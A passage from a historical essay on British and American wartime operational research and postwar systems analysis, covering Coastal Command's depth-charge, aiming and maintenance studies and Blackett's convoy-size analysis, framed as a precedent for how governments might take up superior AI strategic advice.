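# Operations research and systems analysis as precedents for governments acting on superior analysis

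## What the two disciplines were, and what they are asked to show

Operational research and systems analysis are two kinds of advice that scientists and economists gave to the British and American armed forces from the late 1930s onwards. They are among the nearest precedents for asking whether governments and armed forces would act quickly on superhuman strategic advice from artificial intelligence (AI). Such advice would consist of recommendations on war, diplomacy or policy that are reliably better than those of the best human advisers. An organisation that held AI systems of that quality would gain political or military power from their advice only if someone with authority, such as a minister or a general, heard it, believed it and took the risk of acting on it. This condition is easy to overlook, because a good enough plan can seem certain to be carried out.

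None of the historical cases involves an adviser of that kind. But the wartime scientists and the Pentagon's later analysts did bring commanders findings that the commanders' own staffs had not reached, and much evidence survives of what happened next.

### Using the aircraft a command already has

In operational research (Americans say operations research), scientists attached to a command use data from actual operations to improve the use of existing forces and equipment. It began with radar. By 1935 British physicists could detect an approaching aircraft by radio, but the Royal Air Force still had to learn how to turn radar reports into a course for a fighter pilot. From 1936 a team of RAF officers with one scientist, B. G. Dickins, worked out a method in trials at Biggin Hill airfield. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal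 Air Force* (1963), credits the name to A. P. Rowe, a radar administrator, and dates its first use to the air exercises of 1938. By 1941, according to *The Origins of OR* by INFORMS, the American professional society for the field, the term covered any research that helped officers to develop tactics and plan operations, with or without new technology. In much of this work, scientists simply gathered figures and did basic statistics.

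The usual unit was the operational research section, a small group of scientists who worked inside a military headquarters and reported to its commander. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who led the section at RAF Coastal Command when it began in 1941, described the routine in a memorandum that year, which the Air Ministry history reprints. The scientists take the records of some operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats. They work out what the attacks achieved, relate it to the known performance of the weapons, and look for a change of tactics that would improve the results with the same aircraft and bombs. Scientists had to do this at headquarters because the signals, track charts and combat reports were too secret to send to the research establishments.

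William Thomas (2007), a historian of science, argues in *The heuristics of war* that the founders of operations research saw their work as building on the military's own reasoning. He studied the pre-war physics of Blackett and of Philip Morse, who led the US Navy's operations research, and found that both men regarded science as a creative act that depended on the individual's skill and judgement. When they turned to war, they met planners who already had technically sophisticated working rules. The scientists did not try to replace these rules but became, in Thomas's phrase, "scholars of the military's methods", and applied to them the self-discipline they had learned in their own research. If Thomas is right, the most admired scientific advisers of the war began from their clients' reasoning, whereas people usually imagine a superior intelligence bringing reason to those who have none.

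### Choosing which bomber to buy

Systems analysts compare the cost and effectiveness of alternative forces, weapons or policies, including ones that do not yet exist, to advise on what to buy or do. For example, an air force may want a new bomber that can destroy a certain set of targets ten years from now, and manufacturers may offer a fast, expensive aircraft and a slow, cheap one. No squadron has flown either, so there are no combat reports to draw on. The analyst has to estimate what each will cost to build and run, guess what defences the enemy will have by then, and choose a measure of success, such as targets destroyed per dollar or the number of bombers that would survive a surprise attack. A different estimate, guess or measure may change which aircraft comes out ahead.

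Systems analysis took shape at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that advised the US Air Force. After 1945 the pressing question for the American services was which weapons to develop, and RAND could study it with few ties to the firms that would build them. Charles Hitch, who headed RAND's economics department, presented the new work in *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (1955) as wartime operations research extended to broader problems further in the future. He acknowledged that the analyst might have to settle for a better solution instead of the best one, or merely for finding out which assumptions most affected the answer.

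E. S. Quade's RAND memorandum *Military Systems Analysis* (1963) illustrated the change of scale by comparing a fairly narrow application with the design of an entire air-defence system for the United States. Quade divided the work into four stages: formulate the problem, search for data, build a model and explore its consequences, and draw conclusions. Operational research follows similar stages, but its data come from recent operations. Clark Murdock, in a 1974 book on the period quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Difference between operations research and systems analysis* (2020), thought the larger problem was qualitatively harder, since the methods coped badly with political and social factors and nobody had an adequate definition of military worth.

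RAND's own paper *Defense Decisions* (1961) judged that operations research had "a spotty record" in aiding complex decisions on national defence. It said that large models had played only a secondary part in the field's greatest successes, which came when analysts designed something better than what the services had already planned. The best-known example is RAND's study of where to base American bombers.

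### From a finding to an order carried out

Uptake is the whole passage from a finding to an order that people actually carry out. It has five steps:

1. Analysts make the analysis.
2. It reaches someone with the authority to act.
3. That person believes it.
4. That person gives an order.
5. Subordinates carry out the order and report the results.

When everything worked, analysis could lead to action quickly. Before the war Rowe sent three scientists to watch RAF controllers direct fighters during the summer air exercises, and the RAF adopted most of their recommendations at once. But the Air Ministry history also records failures at nearly every step between analysis and action. In the Middle East the operational research section reached full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein, too late for the months when it could have helped most. At Coastal Command, officers decided to develop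 a 600-pound bomb in place of the 250-pound depth charge at a meeting no scientist attended, and the official historians thought the decision almost certainly a mistake. Officers could also distrust the scientists. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett complained that they had "preconceived ideas" and set out to prove them whether or not the ideas were right.

Even a trusted scientist could not issue the order. The head of a section had direct access to the commander-in-chief, but his role was advisory, and his grade was normally equal to wing commander, junior to the heads of the air staff's branches. The last step also needed someone to stay and see it through. In South-east Asia, a statistician named G. M. Lawrence recommended several changes to the organisation of a transport group. His superiors recalled him to Britain just as the work was starting to produce results, and operational research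 there stopped for a time.

These breakdowns have different remedies, which is why the steps are separated. A cleverer adviser, human or machine, can shorten the first step and may help with the third, but will not be invited to the meeting about the bomb just for being clever. The adviser may also be asked the wrong question, since the staff who ask for help may not know where their problem lies. Blackett said that in most of the important cases the research groups had found the vital problems themselves rather than receiving them from the service staffs, according to the Naval Submarine League, which cites Stephen Budiansky's history of the U-boat war.

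### Why "superior" is hard to establish

All this assumes that the advice was better than what the institution would have done without it. Showing that takes more than a success story, as a small example in Blackett's memorandum illustrates. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 per cent more efficient than weapon B, but over some period of operations A scores two successes and B scores four. Do these results show that the department was wrong?

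Under certain assumptions, scattered successes of this sort follow the Poisson distribution. If the average number of hits in a given time is m, the chance of exactly x hits in that time is e^(−m) m^x / x!. Suppose crews use the two weapons equally often and A really is 50 per cent better. Each success then has a 60 per cent chance of being A's, and the chance that A gets two or fewer of the six is about 18 per cent. So the result proves very little. If the tally reached 20 against 40, the chance of A doing so badly would be less than one in ten thousand, and the department would have to reconsider.

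This is the favourable case, because a command that flies every day eventually collects its 60 successes, and may need only weeks if the event is common enough. Even then, the cause can be hard to isolate. After the Burma campaign, an RAF team concluded that air support for the Fourteenth Army had been important, but added that Japanese morale had also suffered from the failed attack on India and the approaching end of the war in Europe.

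Advice on what to buy takes far longer to test. The bomber enters service years after the decision, when the analyst's guesses about enemy defences may have proved wrong, and the rejected aircraft does not exist to compare it with. Some advice is never tested at all. Matthew Fay (2016), in *Rationalizing McNamara's Legacy*, points out that armed forces at peace produce no measurable output by which to judge their efficiency. Fay also describes how Alain Enthoven, a RAND economist who went to the Pentagon in the 1960s, answered an Air Force general who disputed his analysis: "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The reply gave the general no reason to think Enthoven right. Advice that a government turns down also produces no result, so the people who gave it can go on believing that it would have worked.

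A fair test of how recipients respond to analysis therefore depends on what they could have known at the time. A commander can reasonably doubt a finding supported by only six successes, even if it later proves correct.

### Who wrote the record

Advisers wrote much of the history, and they remember the advice that worked. According to its preface, the Air Ministry volume draws mainly on accounts of the individual sections, prepared after the war for the ministry's own science directorate. The INFORMS reading list includes many memoirs and reminiscences by practitioners.

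Selection began during the war. In June 1943 Harold Larnder, one of the pioneers of the work at Fighter Command, wrote a memorandum on the reports of Coastal Command's section. He noted that the scientists gave much of their advice by word of mouth or in notes on files, so it never appeared in a report. Drafts could be blunt inside the command, a privilege Larnder compared to a court jester's. But if an investigation revealed both the best way to use some equipment and that the command had consistently used it poorly, the scientists were to rewrite the report so that no outsider could work out the second point. Reports also needed a covering letter from the air staff before they went out, and Larnder held that the section had failed if the letter did not support its findings. Outsiders would therefore mostly have seen findings that the command had already accepted.

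Morse and George Kimball's textbook on the wartime work includes a story about soldiers queueing to wash their mess kits. There were two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, and an analyst abolished the queue by using three for washing and one for rinsing. In *The Analysts' Bookshelf* (1953), the review column of the American operations research journal, a reviewer who worked at RAND jokingly invented the mess sergeant's version. In it, bacteria multiplied in the single rinsing tub, nearly a third of the unit fell ill, and the cooks added rinsing tubs as soon as the scientist had left. The textbook gives only the analyst's side, so its readers have no way of finding out whether the soldiers kept the new arrangement.

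The historical record is also skewed toward failures. In *Rational Action* (2015), Thomas argues that historians have tended to write about these sciences as morality tales. Tom Kelsey's review in Reviews in History summarises two of them. In one, foolish rulers suffer for neglecting science, and in the other, naive rulers suffer for worshipping it. Authors of both kinds choose episodes that illustrate the failure, and leave out ordinary cases in which a headquarters used part of a sensible paper and forgot the rest. Famous cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often governments accept good advice. They are better evidence of how governments come to use advice and where that process fails.

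### Five questions for each case

Five features of a case seem likely to affect how fast it moved, and the same features apply whether the adviser is a physicist in 1941 or a computer program now.

It matters what was decided, because a commander can change a tactic by signal and change it back the following week, while a decision about the aims of a war commits a whole government. Air Chief Marshal Sir John Slessor told the RAF that operational research was essential in peace and war, but he held that "strategy by slide rule" could usefully supplement, and never replace, the strategic habit of mind that officers acquire over years of study and experience.

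How soon did results show? Quick results settle arguments, including arguments about whether to listen to the analysts next time.

The third question is who sponsored the analysts. Air Chief Marshal Sir Hugh Dowding of Fighter Command asked for a permanent section at his headquarters after seeing scientists at work in the 1939 exercises. The Air Ministry historians thought that relations between scientists and staff depended largely on the commander-in-chief's attitude. An analyst sent by a minister to examine a service's plans starts from a much less comfortable position.

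An institution also stands to lose more by acting on some recommendations than on others. A new way of flying patrols takes nothing from anybody, but cancelling a bomber takes away money, a mission and perhaps careers, and the bomber's defenders will have allies in the legislature.

The last question is whether the recipient could check the work. Blackett told an audience in 1953 that operational research was a slow enquiry by "scientists who have soaked themselves in the atmosphere of an operational command", and he kept the word "experts" for the officers. *Negotiating Expertise*, Thomas's essay on CASTAC's blog about the anthropology of technology, quotes the lecture and adds that officers who could not follow every point could still generally tell whether the work improved their deliberations. They knew the aircraft and the sea, and they would soon see the next month's figures. An officer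 in the 1960s could argue with the assumptions of a nuclear war model, but he would get no figures to test it against, so he had to decide how far to trust the people who had built it.

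## RAF Coastal Command and the U-boats, 1941 to 1943

Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that protected shipping, took the idea of a scientific section from Fighter Command. Fighter Command's scientists had an advantage that few advisers have, because the RAF could hardly use its new warning system without them. Almost everyone who understood radar was a civilian at Bawdsey Manor, the research station on the Suffolk coast. The scientists had also worked with the system's users since before the war. In 1938 a Bawdsey team under E. C. Williams worked out how to combine the readings of several radar stations into one track for each aircraft, which was known as filtering. The team also assessed the operators and found that airmen with six months' daily practice read the screens better than the scientists did.

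When war began, some of these scientists moved to Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, where they investigated almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. In the late summer of 1940 mass raids overloaded the radar chain, and the command asked them to find the weak links. They tested how much traffic the operators and plotters could handle. Most reports were still filtered in a single room at Stanmore, so the scientists recommended that the fighter groups do their own filtering. Fighter Command had already begun to do this in the north of Scotland and the west of England. The Air Ministry historians thought that the rest of the chain might have stayed as it was if the scientists had not argued for the change and shown that it was practicable.

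Air Marshal Sir Sholto Douglas, Dowding's successor, insisted that the scientists answer to him for their work, although the Air Ministry kept nominal control. Later sections followed this pattern. Bomber Command's section began in September 1941 and the first overseas section in February 1942. By March 1945 the RAF's sections employed 200 scientific officers. An Operational Research Centre at the Air Ministry circulated their reports but had no authority over them. Each commander therefore had his own scientists, but by mid-1943 the lack of central direction was starting to hinder work on problems that several commands shared.

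### Blackett's section

Patrick Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941. He had already organised a research group for the anti-aircraft guns, and the command's staff were struggling with ASV, an airborne radar meant to find ships and submarines. His operational research section was formed in June. According to an article on HistoryNet, one recruit recalled that its members included physicists, mathematicians, astronomers and biologists, one of them an expert on oyster reproduction. A Lancaster University history of the section gives an average strength of sixteen and a peak of twenty-five. In January 1942 Blackett left for the Admiralty, where he would study convoy size, among other subjects, and the physicist E. J. Williams (no relation to the Williams who worked at Bawdsey) took over.

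Blackett set out the case for such a group in "Scientists at the Operational Level", the 1941 memorandum that later inspired the US Navy to start its own. He thought that collecting data was enormously important in itself, because operational staffs often did not know what their operations were achieving. The ablest officers held executive posts and had no time for detailed analysis. Blackett expected scientists to find very often that the common-sense view was correct, but he still valued the numbers in such cases because they gave people confidence in their tactics and helped to avoid running the war "by gusts of emotion". He also wanted scientists and staff officers to draft the command's requests for new weapons together, to reduce the risk that laboratories would build something the squadrons did not need or that squadrons would ask for something nobody could build.

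Access to raw reports made some discoveries almost easy. According to HistoryNet, Blackett was looking at the chart of U-boat positions in the naval command centre at Liverpool one night in April 1941. From the hours the aircraft flew and the time U-boats spent on the surface, he worked out on the back of an envelope that crews should have been seeing four times as many U-boats as they were. No pilot could have noticed this from his own patrols, because he could not count the U-boats that had dived before he arrived.

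Fighter Command later showed by accident how much physical closeness mattered. In 1943 it moved its scientists from Stanmore to Garston, near Watford, a few miles away from the operations and intelligence branches. The people and the job stayed the same, but the Air Ministry historians record that the work soon fell below standard.

### Why 100 feet was too deep

Coastal Command began the war with an anti-submarine bomb that hardly worked. Körner (2014) recounts in *Aircraft versus submarine* that a Coastal Command aircraft mistakenly attacked a British submarine, HMS *Snapper*, and hit it directly on the base of the conning tower, but the only damage was four broken light bulbs. The air-dropped depth charge was better because it did not need a direct hit. A device called a pistol, triggered by water pressure, set it off at a chosen depth, and the explosion would probably sink any submarine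 within a certain distance, called the lethal radius. Aircraft dropped several charges in a line, known as a stick.

Coastal Command's early depth-charge attacks sank few U-boats. E. J. Williams analysed the attacks up to August 1941 and found that about 1 per cent had definitely sunk a U-boat and 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one. Another 15 per cent had done some damage.

Crews were setting their depth charges to explode at 100 or 150 feet because they assumed the U-boat would have dived by the time they attacked. Williams found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. A U-boat that had been under for longer might have turned or gone deeper, so the crew could only guess where to drop the charges. Williams estimated that a visible or newly submerged U-boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as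 one that had been under for longer.

If an attack on a long-submerged U-boat is worth 1 point and an attack on a visible or newly submerged one is worth 10, then in 100 attacks the 40 on visible or newly submerged boats are worth 400 points and the other 60 are worth 60. Attacks on U-boats at or near the surface therefore offered about 87 per cent of the possible return.

The 250-pound depth charge had a lethal radius of only 15 to 20 feet. Suppose that the hull of a surfaced U-boat reaches 15 feet down, and take the more generous radius of 20 feet:

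| Depth of explosion | Depths within the lethal radius | Effect on a hull reaching 15 feet down |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 80 to 120 feet | Misses by 65 feet |
| 50 feet | 30 to 70 feet | Misses by 15 feet |
| 25 feet | 5 to 45 feet | Reaches the hull |

A depth charge set to explode at 100 feet would go off too far below a surfaced U-boat to sink it, even if dropped directly on it. A charge set to 25 feet could sink it, but only if it landed very close. With a lethal radius of about 20 feet, a charge exploding 10 feet below the bottom of the hull had to be within about 17 feet of it horizontally.

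The other possible remedy was a more powerful explosive. The chance of catching a U-boat inside the lethal sphere grows with the cube of the radius, so a 20 per cent increase in radius would raise that chance by roughly 75 per cent. But a charge exploding 100 feet down could reach a surfaced hull only if its lethal radius grew from 20 feet to 85. The section still pressed for the better explosive while arguing for the shallower setting.

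### From Williams's report to the new pistol

A paper of December 1939, apparently by an analysis section attached to one of the RAF's armament groups, had already stressed that many U-boats were on or near the surface when aircraft attacked, and that attacks on long-submerged ones would achieve comparatively little. Coastal Command's Air Staff also knew that the surfaced U-boat was the most important target, but had left the depth settings unchanged.

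Williams's report, which could not have been finished before the late summer of 1941, supplied the numbers. Timothy Walton, an independent scholar, describes a long process in which the scientists had to bring evidence to the Air Staff, who changed the depth settings gradually. According to Lancaster University's history, the Admiralty accepted the argument and the setting was reduced to 50 feet by the end of 1941. The scientists still thought this was too deep, and the arithmetic above supports their view.

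The Air Ministry historians, by contrast, write that the charge could not be set off at less than 100 feet at the time of Williams's report. A difference in equipment may explain the disagreement. Kirkby (2019), in an engineering account of anti-submarine weapons, writes that the pistol of the standard naval depth charge operated at 50 feet. That would fit the Lancaster date, although the Navy's charge was a different weapon from the RAF's. On either account, a 25-foot explosion needed a new pistol, which did not arrive until July 1942.

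A better explosive took nearly as long to reach Coastal Command. In December 1939 an Air Ministry committee agreed that a new explosive, RDX, would make the anti-submarine bomb more powerful, but there was too little of it. According to Colin Baxter, Air Marshal Sir Frederick Bowhill, who then led Coastal Command, made "vigorous demands" for more lethal weapons. His support was not enough, because the Admiralty decided who got explosives for the war at sea. In 1941 it gave absolute priority to torpedoes and to hedgehogs, anti-submarine charges that ships fired from mortars. Coastal Command received depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, only in April 1942.

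The 25-foot pistol arrived about eleven months after the last attacks in Williams's data and 31 months after the paper that had first made the point. A better report in 1939 might have forced a decision sooner. By late 1941, much of the remaining delay came from manufacturing and from the Admiralty's allocation of explosives, over which Coastal Command's scientists had no authority and its commander had little.

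### Measuring where the charges fell

Results were still disappointing at the end of 1942, even with the shallower setting. The Air Staff wanted a heavier bomb, while the scientists argued for a larger number of small ones. Neither side had good evidence about how accurately crews were dropping their existing weapons. Aircrew claimed errors of about 20 yards along the line of flight and 10 yards to the side. The Air Staff accepted this as reasonable, but the scientists suspected that the true errors were much larger.

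The scientists measured photographs of real attacks. A camera fitted with a mirror could record the scene, and an analyst could reconstruct a plan of it from the horizon and an object of known size, such as part of the U-boat. The errors were 50 to 60 yards in range and perhaps half that to the side, worse than the scientists had estimated. When they plotted all the sticks of depth charges on one diagram, the centre of the pattern lay about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower.

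The tactical instructions were partly to blame. They required crews to aim ahead of the U-boat to allow for its movement while the charges fell, and crews aimed too far ahead. An error of 60 yards is nine times a lethal radius of 20 feet. The section recommended cancelling the "aim-off forward" order, and according to Walton, kills rose by 50 per cent after the command did so. The correction needed no new equipment or outside permission, but the Air Staff had to accept that experienced crews were wrong about their own accuracy. The photographs were stronger evidence of this than a physicist's opinion.

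The same measurements led to wider spacing between the charges. A stick of six charges dropped 36 feet apart is 180 feet (60 yards) long. That is no longer than the usual error in range, so a typical error could make the whole stick miss the target. The section calculated that a spacing of 100 feet would raise kills from 19 to 26 per cent of attacks. Coastal Command accepted this in March 1943 and issued the report as a tactical memorandum.

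The photographs were an incomplete sample, since even in the summer of 1943 only about a quarter of attacks produced measurable pictures. The scientists also misjudged some equipment. They promoted an early low-level bombsight that failed, and were rather pessimistic about the Mark III, which became the only successful visual sight for low bombing. Even so, crews sank more U-boats by judging the moment of release by eye than with any sight.

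### Paint, radar and maintenance

The U-boats in Blackett's back-of-the-envelope calculation escaped because their lookouts usually saw the aircraft first. Of the U-boats that aircrews sighted up to May 1941, nearly 40 per cent were already diving and another 20 per cent showed only a periscope. Many of the aircraft were bombers with undersides painted black to hide them from searchlights at night, which made them easy to see against a cloudy Atlantic sky by day.

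HistoryNet credits Blackett with finding the cause and the RAF with promptly repainting the aircraft white. According to the Air Ministry history, one of the command's own groups, No. 15, had asked permission in the spring of 1941 to paint the undersides of its aircraft light blue. The scientists encouraged the trials, and by the end of the year the aircraft were white underneath and on the sides. Even a perfectly white aircraft would still look dark, because the light reflected from the sea onto its underside was only about a twentieth as bright as the sky behind it. Walton puts the gain at 20 per cent more U-boats found on the surface, and notes that worse training of U-boat crews may account for some of it. Officers seem to have put up little resistance to the idea, which had partly come from them.

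Early in 1942 Coastal Command's operational research section compared the distances at which different squadrons' airborne radar detected targets. It found that No. 502 Squadron, the only one properly trained for night work in the Bay of Biscay, had markedly worse sets than the rest. Within six weeks the command withdrew the squadron from operations to re-equip it.

The question of how high to fly took much longer to settle. Scientists at the Telecommunications Research Establishment, the government's radar laboratory, theorised that detection range grew with the square root of height, and their trials seemed to confirm it. The Air Staff therefore wanted aircraft to fly high. Some squadrons objected that at height the echo from the sea drowned out the echo from the U-boat. Operational records supported them. Above 500 to 1,000 feet, range grew more slowly than the theory predicted, while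 sea clutter did grow with the square root of height, and flying above 2,000 feet brought little or no gain. The laboratory and the command's signals branch disputed this until the autumn of 1942, when German counter-measures against the radar then in use made the argument irrelevant. For later sets, the command chose the height from operational results. There were scientists on both sides of this dispute, and the operational research section's conclusion was closer to what some of the airmen had been saying.

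Cecil Gordon, a biologist in the section, studied how to get more flying from the same aircraft, a problem few outsiders would have thought scientific. The RAF staffed a squadron according to how many aircraft it had, but Gordon's group pointed out that the mechanics' work depended on how many hours those aircraft flew. Keeping as many aircraft as possible ready for take-off was not always a good aim either, because a squadron could achieve it by flying them less.

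The group tried this on No. 502 Squadron. It added one sortie on each day fit for flying until there was always an aircraft waiting for a mechanic, which showed that the maintenance staff as a whole were fully employed. An observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour, and records of the men's time showed whether any one trade was holding up the rest. In three of the five months of the trial, the squadron beat its previous best for flying per aircraft by 61 per cent, with little change to the maintenance organisation. HistoryNet reports that the method doubled flying hours and that the whole command swiftly adopted it. The trial figure is safer, and is still a large increase from the same number of aircraft.

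Some officers did not welcome this kind of help. T. E. Easterfield, who worked on the study, remembered a base commander greeting him with "Another of these scientists! What the hell can they find to do?" An older officer called Gordon a marvellously efficient chap but no gentleman. When a former colleague of Gordon's took the work to Transport Command in 1944, the technical officers there valued the section's reports, but some senior officers feared that the scientists were going beyond their advisory role. A maintenance plan gave more cause for that fear than a new paint scheme, because it prescribed how commanders should run their squadrons.

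### How much was the analysts' doing

Between 1941 and 1944 the share of attacks on visible U-boats that proved lethal rose from 2 or 3 per cent to about 40 per cent, a 13- to 20-fold improvement. This figure is valuable as evidence about the scientists' work because it covers only attacks on U-boats already in sight, and so excludes most of the contribution of codebreaking, which helped aircraft find U-boats. British and American codebreakers could also read little of the German naval traffic for most of 1942, the year in which Torpex and the 25-foot pistol arrived.

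The effects of the pistol and the explosive are much harder to separate, because they came into service three months apart. *The Cinderella Service*, a history of Coastal Command, lists both among the new armaments of 1942 and adds the Leigh Light, an airborne searchlight that let crews attack at night. A rough calculation gives some idea of how much each change contributed. Kills rose 50 per cent after the aiming order was withdrawn, and the section expected a gain of about 35 per cent from wider spacing. If both gains were real and independent, together they would double the kills, leaving an improvement of between 6 and 10 times for the shallower setting, Torpex, training and everything else. If Torpex lengthened the lethal radius by 30 per cent, by the cube rule it would slightly more than double the kills again, leaving a factor of 3 to 5 for the depth setting, better-trained crews and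 German mistakes. These numbers are all too uncertain to rely on heavily, but they suggest that the scientists' recommendations, including their pressure for better explosives, were responsible for a large part of the rise.

German tactics also mattered, because in April 1943 U-boats began staying on the surface to fight back with anti-aircraft guns, which kept them visible to aircrews for longer. In July and August, when the fire was heaviest, groups of U-boats shot down about 11 per cent of the aircraft that attacked them. The section's figures showed that Germany was still losing far more in these exchanges, and Coastal Command kept attacking from low altitude instead of bombing from a safer height.

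For the wider campaign the scientists had a simple formula:

sightings = speed × hours flown × width searched × density of surfaced U-boats

Suppose aircraft fly for 1,000 hours at 120 miles an hour and effectively search a strip 5 miles wide, covering 600,000 square miles. If there are ten surfaced U-boats per million square miles, crews should see six. If they see only three, and naval intelligence is confident about the density, the effective width must have halved, either because something has gone wrong with the lookout or the radar or because the enemy has found a way to detect the aircraft. The section used this method to follow the contest between British radar and German receivers in the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats had to cross to reach the Atlantic from their French bases.

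In the spring of 1943 a new radar that the Germans could not yet detect drove U-boats to surface by day. Between May and the first week of August, patrols in the Bay of Biscay sank 28 of them and damaged 22. On 5 August the U-boats, under new orders, went back to crossing submerged by day. Thirty-two crossed that month without loss, and in October 70 crossed with the loss of one. The new orders had taken away most of the patrols' targets, though the scientists and crews were as capable as before.

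Winning the Atlantic campaign took more than better attacks. The historian John Buckley argues in *Air Power Review* that Coastal Command effectively brought victory when its aircraft closed the mid-Atlantic gap in air cover in 1943. To close it, the command had to secure long-range aircraft that others also wanted. By Walton's count, aircraft accounted for about 36 per cent of German U-boat losses over the whole war.

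Many of the best-known figures for the section's success, including the 40 per cent, come from the section itself. Walton takes them from a book by C. H. Waddington, a biologist who led the section later in the war. Waddington wrote it as an official report in 1946, and it was not published until 1973, according to the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at Exeter. He had access to records that few others had seen, but he also had reason to be proud of the work. The case for the shallow setting depends least on his account, because any officer in 1941 could have confirmed with simple arithmetic that a charge with a lethal radius of 20 feet, exploding 100 feet down, would not sink a U-boat on the surface.

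## Convoy size and the American research groups, 1942 to 1943

In January 1942 Blackett left Coastal Command for the Admiralty, where he set up a department of naval operational research. His best-known work there was on the size of merchant convoys, and it contradicted what the naval staff believed.

The Navy could have had advice of this kind a generation earlier. David Waters's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (2023) describes how Appleyard, a reserve officer and peacetime electrical engineer, analysed convoy defence mathematically. The Admiralty printed his analysis early in 1918, but nobody acted on it. Waters, who wrote the naval staff's history of the later campaign, found it in the Admiralty's vaults after 1945. Blackett had a department inside the Admiralty to press his findings. He had also fought at Jutland with the Royal Navy in the First World War,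 so the admirals could hardly dismiss him as lacking naval experience.

### The forty-ship convoy

The Admiralty believed large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It considered about forty merchant ships the best size and prohibited convoys of more than sixty. It set the minimum number of escorts at 3 + N/10, where N is the number of merchant ships, so a convoy of twenty needed five escorts and a convoy of sixty needed nine. No one seemed to know where this formula had come from, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, which retells Blackett's account of the convoy study. That account is in his wartime recollections, which he reprinted in *Studies of War* (1962).

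Blackett's department had been asked to measure how well ships and aircraft protected convoys, not to study convoy size, as Brian McCue explains in his review of *Blackett's War*, Stephen Budiansky's history of this work. The department found that more escorts reduced losses and that about eight hours of air cover a day cut them by a third. But U-boats were sinking ships at a crippling rate in the autumn of 1942, and the Navy could not count on more aircraft arriving soon. The scientists therefore looked for something the Admiralty could change quickly with the ships it already had.

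They noticed that the escort formula did not fit the belief in small convoys. Three convoys of twenty ships, with five escorts each, have fifteen escorts between them. If the same sixty ships sailed together, the formula would ask for only nine, so pooling the convoys would leave six to spare. The scientists then examined the losses of the previous two years:

| Convoys | Average size | Ships lost | Average loss per convoy |
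|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than 40 ships | 32 | 2.5% | 0.8 ships |
| Larger than 40 ships | 54 | 1.1% | 0.6 ships |

The last column follows from the other two. A large convoy had two-thirds more ships than a small one but lost no more, and each ship in it was more than twice as safe.

An admiral had good reason not to reorganise the Atlantic convoys on these figures alone, because loss rates also differed greatly between routes. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of the American analysts' wartime history, tabulates the North Atlantic convoys of August 1942 to January 1943. The faster eastbound convoys lost 1.3 per cent of their ships and the slower ones 4.6 per cent, though both averaged about forty ships. That gap is wider than the one Blackett's department found between large and small convoys. If large convoys had happened to sail more often on the safer routes or in the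 quieter months, they would have had lower loss rates even if size made no difference, so the scientists needed to show why size should matter.

### Why a bigger convoy is easier to guard

Blackett expected the Admiralty to be reluctant, and his department spent several weeks collecting more evidence, including what captured U-boat crews had said about their attacks. The department divided the danger to a merchant ship into three parts: the chance that a U-boat would sight the convoy, the chance that it would then get through the escorts, and the chance that it would sink that particular ship once inside.

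A large convoy was about as likely to be sighted as a small one. A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many there were for each mile of the convoy's perimeter. A U-boat that got inside sank about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy, because it always had more targets than it could attack.

A large convoy needs fewer escorts per merchant ship because the merchant ships fill an area while the escorts guard only its perimeter. If ships keep the same distance apart, doubling their number doubles the area but lengthens the perimeter by only about 41 per cent, since the perimeter grows with the square root of the number of ships.

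Suppose that two convoys of thirty ships each have six escorts, as the formula required, and that each has a perimeter of 20 miles. Now combine them:

| | Two convoys of 30 | One convoy of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Escorts | 12 in all | 12 |
| Perimeter to guard | 40 miles in all | 28 miles |
| Gap between escorts | 3.3 miles | 2.4 miles |
| Convoys for U-boats to find | 2 | 1 |

Suppose also that U-boats find any given convoy half the time. When they find a small convoy, they get through its screen twice and sink one ship each time. The two small convoys will then lose two ships on average, or 3.3 per cent. With the same gap between escorts, the combined convoy would lose one. If the tighter screen also reduced the number of break-ins in proportion to the gap, the loss would fall to about 0.7 ships, or 1.2 per cent. If the Admiralty instead gave the sixty ships the nine escorts in its formula,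 the gap would still be slightly narrower than before, and three escorts could go elsewhere.

According to the American chapter, a U-boat inside a big convoy gained little from the extra ships because its torpedoes could not reach the more distant columns. A torpedo with a range of 5,000 yards, fired from 2,000 yards to one side, could pass through only about three columns of ships. The analysts put its chance of hitting a ship at 44 per cent, so a salvo of four would score 1.76 hits on average.

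The same analysts were less sure that convoy size had no effect on sightings, because a large convoy makes more smoke and noise. They assumed that the distance at which a U-boat could detect a convoy grew with the cube root of the number of ships. On that assumption, a convoy of sixty is 26 per cent more likely to be found than a convoy of thirty. This raises the expected loss in the example from 0.7 ships to 0.9, still less than half of what the two small convoys would lose.

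Their figures for wolf-pack attacks in 1941 and 1942, in which several U-boats gathered around one convoy, test the theory more directly:

| Ships in convoy | Attacks | Average escorts | Average ships lost | Share of convoy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–24 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 24% |
| 25–34 | 11 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 35–44 | 13 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 16% |
| 45–54 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 9–11% |
| 55 and over | 2 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 14% |

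For convoys of up to 54 ships, the number of ships lost per attack barely changed with convoy size, though the larger convoys had no more escorts than the smaller ones. The last row contains only two attacks, in which the packs averaged 7.5 U-boats, more than in any other row. The sample of 41 attacks is small, but the results agree with what the prisoners' accounts suggested.

### Some weeks of earnest argument

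McCue writes that Blackett found the pattern in the figures and that another analyst then came up with the reasoning about perimeters. Before making his recommendation, Blackett also tested his conclusion by asking himself which size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic.

The naval staff's position had practical as well as doctrinal support. *OR in the Atlantic*, on the hobbyist blog Naval Gazing, lists two practical objections to large convoys. They were generally slower, because ships lose speed in keeping station on one another, and they put more strain on ports because all the ships arrived together. Both problems reduced the cargo that a given fleet could carry in a year.

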